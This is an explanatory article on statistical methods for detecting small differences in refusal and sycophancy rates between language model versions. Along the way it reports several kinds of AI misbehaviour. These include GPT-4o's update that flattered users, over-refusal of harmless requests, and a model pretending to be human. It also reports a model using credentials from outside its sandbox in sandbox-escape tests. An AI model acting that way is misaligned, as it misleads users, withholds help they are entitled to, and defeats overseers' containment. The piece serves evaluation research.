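# Detecting small behavioural differences between AI models

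## What counts as a small behavioural difference

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, release new versions every few months and often retrain versions that people already use. Retraining changes how a model behaves as well as what it can do. Some changes are obvious after a few hours of use. Others amount to a percentage point or less. For example, the new version might decline slightly more harmless requests, or give in slightly more often when a user insists on a mistake. To find such a change, researchers run both versions through an evaluation, which is a set of prompts or test cases (items) with a rule for scoring the responses. They then compare the two behaviour rates, meaning the share of each model's responses that show the behaviour.

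No agreed threshold separates small differences from large ones. In practice, a difference is small when it is about the size of the measurement error, so a difference of one percentage point can be easy to detect in one evaluation and undetectable in another. Small differences can still matter a lot. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each encountered the relevant situation once a week, a difference of one percentage point would affect five million conversations a week.

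### Refusal, sycophancy and residual behaviour

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, but refusing a harmless one is a fault, usually called over-refusal. Even this simple behaviour can be hard to classify, because a model can decline the literal request and then supply half of what the user wanted, and someone has to decide whether that counts as a refusal.

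Sycophancy is much harder to define. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found the word applied to agreeing with false claims, praising excessively, and withholding criticism. Of the 106 experts they also surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours qualify, especially softened feedback and a deferential tone. The choice of definition can reverse a result. Gemini, Google's model family, ranks as the most sycophantic on SycEval, which tests whether models give in to factual rebuttals, and as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in open-ended advice.

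A narrow definition works best for measuring small differences, and Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) give one in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the correct answer. Sycophantic agreement occurs when *y* = *c* although *c* ≠ *y\**, as when the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model agrees. If the user's claim is right, repeating it is genuine agreement. The researchers keep only items that the model answers correctly and stably when the prompt contains no opinion, because otherwise ignorance would be mistaken for deference. They treat praise of the user as a separate behaviour. By adding a vector to the model's internal activations, they could raise or lower agreement and praise almost independently, so two versions of a model may well differ in only one of them. A single "sycophancy score" that combines them would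 dilute the difference.

Residual behaviour is what remains of a behaviour after training meant to remove it. OpenAI reported changes to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, released in August 2025, but Ye and colleagues point out that on the ELEPHANT benchmark the model remains substantially sycophantic in advice about personal matters. Residual behaviour is often rare, or confined to situations the training did not cover.

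### From one item to a difference between models

Measuring a behavioural difference takes several steps, each of which can introduce error. The model responds to an item, such as a request for help with a crime scene in a novel. A classifier then labels the response as a refusal or not. The classifier may be a keyword rule, another model acting as judge, or a probe on the responding model's internal activations. The share of responses labelled as refusals is the model's behaviour rate, and subtracting one model's rate from the other's gives the difference.

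The items are a sample of the prompts users might send, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different rate. This error shrinks as the sample grows. The items may also never create the situation in which the behaviour appears, which is a worse error that a larger sample does not reduce.

Chance also affects the response step, because models normally pick their words with some randomness and may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Test conditions matter too. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026; a system card is a developer's published account of its tests on a model) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% of sensitive but harmless requests without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. On the claude.ai website, where the model has such instructions, it refused 1.54%. The gap between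 these two set-ups of the same model is nearly one percentage point, as large as many of the differences that people hope to find between models.

Labelling errors can also make two models look different when they behave the same. A classifier can flag a response that does not show the behaviour (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative), and it may make these mistakes more often on one model's style of writing than on the other's. *GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on the GPT-5.5 system card, describes a possible case. The new model seemed to pretend to be human and to give overconfident answers more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI thought that unequal false positives might be the cause. The commentator advises assuming the worst until someone has checked, which seems right for a safety decision but leaves the size of the difference unknown.

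The behaviour rate is an average over items, so it depends on the mix of items. Software developer Simon Willison's weblog quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A sample with more spiritual questions would have produced a higher average from the same model.

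Subtracting one model's rate from another's removes only the errors that affect both models equally, so both need to go through the same version of the evaluation. Anthropic warns under its tables that results for older models vary between system cards because of routine updates to the evaluations. The difference between a rate in an old card and a rate in a new one therefore includes the effect of these updates as well as the difference between the models.

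### How OpenAI missed a change in GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

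Before the update's release, offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts without live users, "generally looked good". In A/B tests, the small group of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and A/B test results and launched the update.

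OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy. The failure was therefore in the first step, the choice of items, and ten times as many prompts of the same kinds would not have helped. The A/B tests had a different weakness: they measured approval, partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on those same ratings. OpenAI concedes that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. A rise in approval was therefore to be expected whether the model had become more useful or just more flattering, so the tests could not distinguish the two.

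Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting the automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. He may be right, but that is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not report how often testers feel a similar unease about updates that turn out fine, so it is hard to judge how much weight their impression deserved.

OpenAI had tested the component changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Several shifts that are each too slight to cause concern can add up. OpenAI had expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but its account gives no sycophancy rate for either version, so the size of the change is unknown.

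### Absolute, relative and standardised differences

If one model refuses 4% of harmless prompts and another refuses 3%, the absolute difference is one percentage point. The relative difference is a 25% decrease if the first model is the baseline, or a 33% increase if the second is. All three figures are correct, but they give different impressions of how large the difference is.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the vulnerabilities in a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, and describes this as a 10.2% relative increase. The same difference is 8.3 points in absolute terms, or a 44% relative drop in the share of vulnerabilities missed, from 18.7% to 10.4%. According to the article, Anthropic also recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests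 with Fable 5.2 than with its predecessor, but the article gives no base rate. The drop would be 1.1 points if the older model's safeguards had blocked 2% of requests, but only about 0.1 points if they had blocked 0.2%.

A standardised difference expresses the gap in relation to how much the outcome varies. For scores on a numerical scale, the usual choice is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely single scores spread. For rates, a common choice is Cohen's *h*:

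*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. Yes-or-no outcomes vary most when the rate is 50% and least near 0% or 100%, and the arcsine corrects for this. One percentage point gives *h* = 0.02 between 50% and 51%, about 0.055 between 3% and 4%, and 0.20 between 0% and 1%. By convention 0.2 already counts as "small", so most of the differences at issue here are well below what the statistical textbooks call small. The absolute difference is the better guide to how many users a change affects, while the standardised one is closer to how hard the change is to detect.

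### Telling a difference from noise

Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain a model's actions), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is clear without a statistical test. Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by only about four scenarios, and a second run might well reverse their order.

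The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate if researchers repeated the test many times, each time with a fresh set of items drawn in the same way. For *n* independent responses and a behaviour rate *p*, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that refuses 100 of 1,000 prompts has a refusal rate of 10% and a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

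A 95% confidence interval usually runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above, here from 8.1% to 11.9%. If the sampling were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling, so a biased classifier or badly chosen items can shift the whole interval away from the true rate.

The usual confidence interval doesn't work well for rates near zero. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes a test on 300 harmless prompts about elections. Claude Opus 5, without a system prompt, refused 0.17% (± 0.33%) of them. One refusal in 600 responses gives 0.17%, which would fit two responses per prompt, and 1.96 standard errors for that count come to 0.33 points, so the ± is very probably half the width of a 95% interval. But the lower end of that interval is below zero, which is impossible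 for a rate. An exact binomial calculation, treating the 600 responses as independent, gives a range from about 0.004% to 0.9%. Mythos 5.1 refused none of the prompts, and the card reports its rate as 0% with no interval. Yet a model with a true refusal rate of 1% would refuse none of 300 prompts about one time in twenty, so two models that both score zero on such a set could still differ by most of a percentage point.

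The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models had the same true rate. A p-value of 0.03 means this would happen 3% of the time. It is not the probability that the models are the same, and it does not show whether the difference is big enough to matter.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. A test with 80% power for a one-point difference will miss one such difference in five. A design's minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference it detects with a stated power, usually 80%. Without it, a negative result is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's election results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 "but within the margin of error". That result is compatible with either no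 change or a real decline too small for the test to detect. In the Fable 5.1 card, Mythos 5.1 handled 60% (± 14%) of long conversations about suicide and self-harm appropriately, against 54% (± 14%) for Mythos 5. These intervals are too wide to show whether the six-point difference is real.

### Rare strong effects and common weak effects

An average difference of one percentage point can come from two very different changes in behaviour. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the old version refuses item *i*, and *q*ᵢ the probability that the new version does. The difference in behaviour rate is the average of *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ over all items. On 2,000 items, that average is one point if 20 items go from never refused to always refused and the rest stay the same. It is also one point if the refusal probability of every item rises from 3% to 4%. In both cases, the new version produces 20 more refusals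 on average.

The two cases give different item-by-item results when each item gets one response from each version. In the first case, if the unaffected items always keep the same label, exactly 20 items change, all in the same direction. In the second, refusals vary by chance, so on average the new version refuses about 78 items that the old one doesn't, and the old version refuses about 58 that the new one doesn't.

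Detecting a rare strong effect requires many different prompts. If 1% of prompts are affected, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of missing all of them, and rerunning that set won't reveal the effect. Once an affected prompt is found, a handful of repeated responses are enough to confirm the effect, and someone who reads the affected prompts side by side may see what they have in common. Reading helps little with a common weak effect, because no prompt stands out. Telling a 3% rate from a 4% rate on a single prompt would take thousands of responses, so detecting the effect requires either pooling responses over many prompts or using a response scale fine enough to register a slight shift on each one.

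Real differences tend to fall somewhere between the two. On harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time and Opus 5 did so 96.34% of the time. Anthropic traces most of this 1.67-point gap to illegal substances, one of the sixteen policy areas in the test. If the areas carry equal weight, the gap within that area must be more than 13 points. This breakdown suggests a specific habit rather than the general loss of caution an engineer might look for after seeing only the overall figure. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request and then go on to related practical detail.

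### Two models and 2,000 prompts

In a made-up example, two models, A and B, each respond once to the same 2,000 harmless prompts. Model A refuses 80 of them (4%) and model B refuses 60 (3%).

| | B refuses | B answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| **A answers** | 30 | 1,890 | 1,920 |
| **Total** | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

Both models refuse 30 prompts and both answer 1,890, so they behave alike on 1,920. The other 80 are discordant pairs, meaning items on which the two models receive different labels. Only A refuses 50 of them, and only B refuses 30. (A also refuses 80 prompts in total, but this is a coincidence.) Because each model gave only one response per prompt, the table doesn't show whether A would refuse some of the 50 every time, or whether most of them would come out differently on a second run.

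## Comparing two models on the same prompts

In the made-up example, model A refused 80 of the 2,000 prompts and model B refused 60 of the same prompts. To judge whether this difference of one percentage point is more than noise, an analyst divides it by its standard error, which gives the z-score. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05, the usual cut-off for statistical significance. Using only the two totals gives a z-score of about 1.7, which falls short of that cut-off. If the analyst also uses the table of which prompts each model refused, the z-score rises to about 2.2 and the difference is significant.

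### Why shared prompts reduce the noise

A yes-or-no outcome with rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0384 for model A and 0.0291 for model B. If each model had answered its own random sample of 2,000 prompts, the sampling errors in the two rates would be independent and their variances would add. The standard error of the difference would be

√((0.0384 + 0.0291) / 2,000) = 0.0058

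or 0.58 percentage points, which gives z = 1.72 and a p-value of 0.085.

Some harmless prompts sound more dangerous than others, and both models are more likely to refuse those. If both models answer the same prompts, a sample that happens to contain many of these raises both refusal rates, and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of the increase. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to an exam. Someone who scores 60% on last year's exam may have had easier questions than someone who scores 50% on this year's. If both take the same exam, a ten-point gap is better evidence that one is the better student.

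To put a number on this, let *Aᵢ* be 1 if model A refuses prompt *i* and 0 if it answers, let *Bᵢ* be the same for model B, and let *Dᵢ* = *Aᵢ* − *Bᵢ*. The average of *Dᵢ* over all prompts is the difference between the two rates. Its variance for a single prompt is

Var(*D*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*)

The covariance, Cov(*A*, *B*), is the share of prompts that both models refuse minus the share they would both refuse if their refusals were unrelated. Here it is 30/2,000 − 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0138. The variance therefore falls from 0.0675 to 0.0399 and the standard error from 0.58 to 0.45 points. The z-score rises to 2.24, with a p-value of 0.025 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 1.88 points.

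Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, reach the same variance directly from the discordant pairs. If only A refuses *b* prompts and only B refuses *c* prompts, out of *n*, then

Var(*D*) = (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²

In the example this is 0.04 − 0.0001 = 0.0399. The second term is tiny when the difference is small, so the noise depends almost entirely on how many prompts the models disagree about. A one-point difference can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on that number. The table compares the running example with the two extremes described earlier, a rare strong effect and a common weak one.

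| Pattern | Only A refuses | Only B refuses | Standard error (points) | z | Prompts for 80% power at one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always refuses 20 prompts that B always answers | 20 | 0 | 0.22 | 4.5 | 780 |
| Running example | 50 | 30 | 0.45 | 2.2 | 3,130 |
| A refuses every prompt with probability 4%, B with 3% | 78 | 58 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 5,300 |

Pairing doesn't help in the last row because every prompt is equally likely to draw a refusal, so the models have no shared variation to cancel. More generally, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits each score into the model's expected score on that prompt and a random part that changes from run to run. The random parts are independent between models, so pairing removes variation between prompts but not the randomness of the responses.

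Using the same prompts for both models helps more when their results are more strongly correlated. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares neighbouring models in a public top ten on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice knowledge test with 12,032 questions. The second and third models differed by 1.73 points, and their question-by-question results had a correlation of 0.93, so 778 questions would be enough to detect a difference of that size with 80% power. The fifth and sixth differed by slightly more, 1.88 points, but their correlation was only 0.45, so detecting the difference with the same power would take 5,786 questions.

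The benefit of pairing can also be modest. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) tested six small open models on 1,497 questions from the same benchmark. Pairing cut the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 to 1.3 points, but 5 of the 15 differences were significant with or without it. Two successive versions of one model probably agree more often than these six did, so pairing should help more when comparing them.

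### McNemar's test

The standard significance test for such a table dates from 1947 and bears the name of the statistician Quinn McNemar. If two models have the same refusal rate, then a prompt on which they disagree is equally likely to be one that only A refuses or one that only B refuses. McNemar's statistic measures how far the discordant pairs depart from an even split:

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (50 − 30)² / 80 = 20² / 80 = 5

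When the rates are equal, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Values above 3.84 then occur 5% of the time, and values of 5 or more about 2.5% of the time. The square root of 5 is 2.236, almost the same as the paired z-score of 2.239. They differ slightly because McNemar's version computes the variance assuming equal rates, so the second term of the formula above is zero.

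The statistic does not depend on the 1,920 prompts on which the models agree. These prompts carry no information about which model refuses more, so researchers can save money by leaving out prompts whose label rarely changes. The agreeing prompts do affect the measured size of the effect, since 20 extra refusals are one percentage point in 2,000 prompts and ten in 200.

The chi-squared curve is only an approximation. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses an exact version that treats the discordant pairs as tosses of a fair coin:

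*b* ~ Binomial(*b* + *c*, ½)

The p-value, about 0.033, is the probability that 80 tosses split at least as unevenly as 50 to 30 in either direction. A third version approximates the exact one by subtracting 1 from the gap between *b* and *c* before squaring it. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this "continuity correction", which gives a statistic of 19²/80 = 4.51 and a p-value of 0.034 in the example.

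The exact version of McNemar's test is the safer choice for rare behaviours, though it loses some power. With five discordant pairs that all point the same way, its p-value is 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.0625, so it needs at least six discordant pairs to reach significance at the 5% level, however many prompts the models agree on. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, all versions of the test kept the false-positive rate within about one percentage point of 5%. In settings designed to give 80% power, the original version had a median power of 79%, and the exact and corrected versions had 76%.

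The choice between the original and exact versions of McNemar's test can decide a borderline case. On the 10,042 items of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense text completion, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 points. Kotawala reports a p-value of 0.049 from the original test and 0.054 from the exact one. Analysts should pick a version before they see the data, and a finding that is significant under only one version is weak.

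### How many prompts a comparison needs

Miller gives a formula for the number of items. Let *x*_A and *x*_B be the two models' expected scores on an item, such as their probabilities of refusing it. The variance of the difference between them, across items, is

ω² = Var(*x*_A) + Var(*x*_B) − 2 Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)

Let σ²_A and σ²_B be the average variance that comes from the randomness of each model's responses, and let the models answer each item *K*_A and *K*_B times. To detect a true difference of δ, the evaluation needs

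*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² (ω² + σ²_A/*K*_A + σ²_B/*K*_B) / δ²

independent items. Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect of an evaluation whose size is already fixed:

δ = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β) √((ω² + σ²_A/*K*_A + σ²_B/*K*_B) / *n*)

For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, so the true difference has to be at least 2.80 standard errors. If it were only 1.96 standard errors, the measured difference would fall below the cut-off half the time. The additional 0.84 reduces this to one time in five.

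With one response per prompt, the bracketed term in Miller's formula is the paired variance, 0.0399 in the running example. The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × 0.45, or about 1.25 points. Detecting a one-point difference with 80% power takes about 3,130 prompts, and detecting a half-point difference takes about 12,500.

Miller illustrates the benefit of repeated answers with a hypothetical evaluation of 198 items whose difficulty varies widely. He sets ω² to 1/9 and each model's response variance, σ², to 1/6. Increasing the number of answers per item from one to ten then lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (With exactly 198 items, the formula gives 13.3 and 7.6. Miller also assumes two uniformly distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5, for which ω² should be 1/12. Correcting this gives 12.9 and 6.8.) Further repeats add little because they shrink only the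 σ² terms. On Miller's inputs, even unlimited answers per item would leave a minimum detectable effect of 6.6 points.

When new items are available, adding them is better than collecting more answers to the same items. Ten answers to each of 198 items and one answer to each of 1,980 items both take 1,980 responses, but the larger set would lower Miller's figure to about 4.2 points.

Miller advises against reducing response noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. If a model's chances of being right on true-or-false items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero makes every chance either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between items. In another of his examples, the average score changes from 67% to 75%, so the test no longer measures the model that people use.

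Miller's sample-size formula is for paired comparisons. He introduces it with the words "We assume a paired analysis", and ω² contains the covariance term that pairing adds. Kotawala wrongly describes the formula as unpaired, and reports that the paired McNemar formula needs a median of 2.15 times fewer items on 40 real model comparisons. With one answer per item, the two formulas are the same, so this is not a reduction relative to Miller's method. The factor of 2.15 is a fair estimate of how much pairing reduces the number of items needed compared with treating the models as if they had answered separate samples. The corresponding factor in the running example is 1.7.

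Kotawala also warns, correctly, against the shortcut of computing 2.80²/*h*², where *h* is Cohen's standardised difference between two rates, and multiplying by 1 minus the correlation between the models. This counts the variance of one model instead of two, so it gives about half the number of prompts needed. For the running example, it gives roughly 1,550 prompts instead of 3,130.

All these formulas need a variance, which is unknown before the test. Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on more than 100,000 pairs of models, that the variance of a paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of a single model's score. The running example fits well, with a paired-difference variance of 0.0399 and a variance of 0.0384 for model A's score. By this rule, detecting a one-point difference takes about 3,000 items when the rate is near 4% and about 19,600 when it is near 50%. But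 Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so for refusal or sycophancy it is safer to estimate the variance from a pilot run or an earlier comparison of similar versions.

When a design is too complicated for a power formula, researchers can estimate its power by simulation, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) describes. They assume a true difference and a rate of agreement between the models, generate thousands of artificial datasets on those assumptions, and run the planned test on each. The estimated power is the share of datasets that give a significant result in the right direction. The agreement rate is a guess, so it makes sense to try several values.

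### Significant results from underpowered designs

In the running example, the observed difference of one point is significant even though it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect of 1.25 points. An observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here 0.88 points, whereas the minimum detectable effect is a true difference of 2.80 standard errors. An observed difference between 0.88 and 1.25 points is therefore significant, but the design would often miss a true difference of that size. If the true difference is exactly one point, a study with 2,000 prompts has about 61% power, so a repeat with fresh prompts would fail to find a significant difference about four times in ten.

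Card and colleagues stress that a significant result does not show that the experiment had high power. This matters, they explain, because significant results from low-powered experiments tend to exaggerate the difference. Suppose the true difference between A and B is only half a point, which gives the test about 20% power. The test reaches significance only when the measured difference is at least 0.88 points, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference by at least 75%, and the average one is about 1.1 points. About one in 200 significant results has the wrong sign. Statisticians call the exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error and the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error.

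Card and colleagues found that the problem was common in language research. SST-2, a set of 1,821 sentences for testing whether a model recognises positive and negative opinions, had an estimated minimum detectable effect of 1.02 points against the best model of the time. Papers that claimed a new record reported an average improvement of 0.57 points. The researchers estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they collected had adequate power. Those tests are now obsolete, but many behaviour evaluations are smaller. Anthropic's election test has 300 prompts, about a sixth of the size of SST-2.

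Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference, because the result only restates the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a power of about 50%. The 61% figure above is informative only if one point was the difference of interest before the data came in.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

So far we have treated every prompt as an independent draw, but many evaluations contain groups of related prompts, such as several questions about one text or several paraphrases of one scenario. A model that refuses one paraphrase will probably refuse the others, so each extra paraphrase adds less information than a new scenario would. The ordinary standard error ignores this and comes out too small.

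The clustered standard error corrects for correlation within clusters. For each prompt, the analyst takes the deviation of *Dᵢ* from the average difference, then adds up the deviations within each cluster. To get the standard error, the analyst squares the cluster totals, sums them, takes the square root, and divides by *n*. The result is close to the ordinary standard error when the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, because they mostly cancel, and larger when they tend to have the same sign. If the scores within each cluster are perfectly correlated, each cluster counts as one observation.

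Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. For an Anthropic model, the ordinary standard error of the average score was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, three times as large. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for one model's score. The increase is often smaller for a paired difference, because a passage that is hard for both models affects them alike. The remaining increase comes from one model doing relatively better on some passages than on others.

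A simple formula shows what clustering could do to the running example. With clusters of equal size *m*, the variance grows by the design effect,

DE = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

where ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the differences *Dᵢ* are within a cluster. Suppose the 2,000 prompts are really 400 scenarios with five paraphrases each, and the ICC is 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, the standard error rises from 0.45 to 0.60 points, and the z-score falls from 2.24 to 1.67. The difference is no longer significant, and the minimum detectable effect is 1.7 points instead of 1.25.

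Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. If A and B answer each of the 2,000 prompts ten times, they produce 20,000 pairs of responses, and a program that treats these as independent will report a standard error of about 0.14 points. That is too small, because there are still only 2,000 prompts and another sample of prompts would give a different result. Miller's remedy is to average the ten answers to each prompt, then compute the paired standard error from the 2,000 averages.

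Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, shows how much treating repeated runs of a task as independent can overstate the sample size. The study tests whether coding models do better when each comment on a program quotes the line it refers to. Lamberti ran 36 tasks 13 times under each condition, which gave 468 pairs per model. The differences in the length of Claude Sonnet's answers had an intraclass correlation of 0.78 within tasks, so the design effect was 10.3 and the 468 pairs carried about as much information as 45 independent ones. The initial sample-size calculation treated the pairs as independent, and Lamberti concedes that it does not apply to the final analysis, which uses one average difference per task.

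### Unresolved gaps on public leaderboards

Kotawala applied these methods to two public leaderboards, using a measure called the resolution ratio:

*q* = *N* / *N*\*

*N* is the number of items in the evaluation, and *N*\* is the number it would need to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. Their ratio is *q* = *N*/*N*\*. A gap is "resolved" if *q* is at least 1, which means the observed difference is at least 2.80 standard errors. The running example has *q* = 2,000/3,130 = 0.64. The HellaSwag comparison of Gemma and Llama has a *q* of about one half, even though its p-value was just below 0.05.

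On the older leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons between models of seven to eight billion parameters were unresolved. These included all seven gaps of two points or less and no gap above five points. Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacently ranked models were unresolved, even though the benchmark has 12,032 questions.

For a single pair, the ratio is the squared z-score divided by 2.80², so it contains no information beyond the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges. It also uses the observed difference, which comes close to the after-the-fact power calculation that Card and colleagues warn against. Kotawala defends this by saying that *q* describes the benchmark, not which model is better. That seems fair as long as readers remember that a statistically significant difference can still be "unresolved". In practice, the ratio is useful as a warning that a ranking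 might change with a new set of questions.

When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters, the number of unresolved gaps rose from 4 to 6 of 9. The fourth and fifth models differed by 6.61 points, which 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But the gap came mainly from particular subjects. Because the clusters averaged 859 questions, the design effect was 31.5 even though the ICC was only 0.036, and this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions.

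The number of unresolved gaps depends on how the questions are clustered. Splitting each subject in half gave 5 and grouping questions by difficulty gave all 9, while random groups gave the original 4. Fourteen clusters are few for estimating a correlation, though the count was 5 or 6 in 99.9% of Kotawala's resamples of the subjects. Correcting for subjects is necessary for predicting the result on other subjects, but not for finding out which model is better on these 14 in these proportions, since the subjects can then be treated as fixed. The same choice arises when a refusal test covers a fixed list of policy areas.

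### Detecting a drop of 0.3 points

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make it worse. One such method is quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. They compared each cheaper version with the original on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, and applied the exact McNemar test to the pooled results. They used a one-sided test, which can detect only a decline and halves the p-value whenever a decline appears. This is suitable when only one direction matters, but the two-sided version is appropriate for a change in refusals, where an increase and a decrease both matter.

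The first versions tested should not have differed at all. Running the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model a second time changed the score on 1.3% of the questions, and switching to other hardware or software changed it on up to 2.8%. This happened at temperature zero, where a model should in theory always give the same answer. Rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. Scores rose about as often as they fell, and the test flagged none of these versions.

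It did flag a version of the same model that keeps intermediate results in an 8-bit format. Accuracy fell by 0.79 points (standard error 0.19, one-sided p = 0.00002). Someone reading the benchmarks one at a time might have missed the decline, because several showed no drop and one showed a slight improvement.

The same method applied to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced the smallest difference that the researchers call significant. Accuracy fell by 0.29 points on 20,282 questions, with a standard error of 0.14. Pairing was essential, since separate samples of that size would have given a standard error of 0.49 points. The claim that the test can "confidently" attribute a drop of 0.3 points to real degradation is too strong. The pooled test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.025, or about 0.05 two-sided, and one of the two other ways of combining the benchmarks gave 0.076. The researchers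 flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05, and they tested more than a dozen versions, so an occasional false alarm is likely. Even with a one-sided test, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.36 points. The drop of 0.29 is therefore another significant result from an underpowered design, unlike the drop of 0.79, which is secure.

The reruns are worth copying in any study of small behavioural differences. In the running example, a second run of model A on the same 2,000 prompts would show how many of the 80 discordant pairs come from A's own inconsistency. If A disagrees with itself on 70 prompts and B is equally inconsistent, most of the variance is response noise, and collecting ten answers per prompt from each model would lower the minimum detectable effect from 1.25 to about 0.6 points. If each model disagrees with itself on only 10 prompts, ten answers would lower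 it only to about 1.2, so the researchers would need more prompts.

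## Choosing prompts and response scales that register small shifts

Researchers can make an evaluation more sensitive to small differences without adding prompts, either by choosing prompts on which the two models are likely to disagree or by recording more about each response than a yes or a no.

### Prompts that never change their label

McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which two models agree. Kübler and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines the power of the test:

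SNR = δ √(*N*/*p*)

Here δ is the difference between the two rates, *N* is the number of prompts, and *p* is the flip probability, the share of prompts on which the models disagree. In the running example the ratio is 0.01 × √(2,000/0.04) = 2.24. Deleting the prompts on which A and B agree lowers *N* to 80 and raises *p* to 1 and δ to 20/80 = 0.25. The ratio is then 0.25 × √80 = 2.24, the same as before, so the other 1,920 prompts took compute to run but did not help detect the difference.

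Nobody knows in advance which 80 prompts those will be. Kübler and colleagues guess by looking for items whose result changes when they add a little noise. They ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten times on MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3, and it was either right every time or wrong every time on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. They dropped these questions and compared the original model with two lower-precision versions. They report that 6,807 questions remained, although the subtraction gives 6,428, and they don't explain the other 379. The smaller set kept 86% of the flips for a version with 4-bit weights and 89% for a version that keeps intermediate results in 8 bits. If the lost flips were split between gains and losses like the rest, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by only 6% or 7%.

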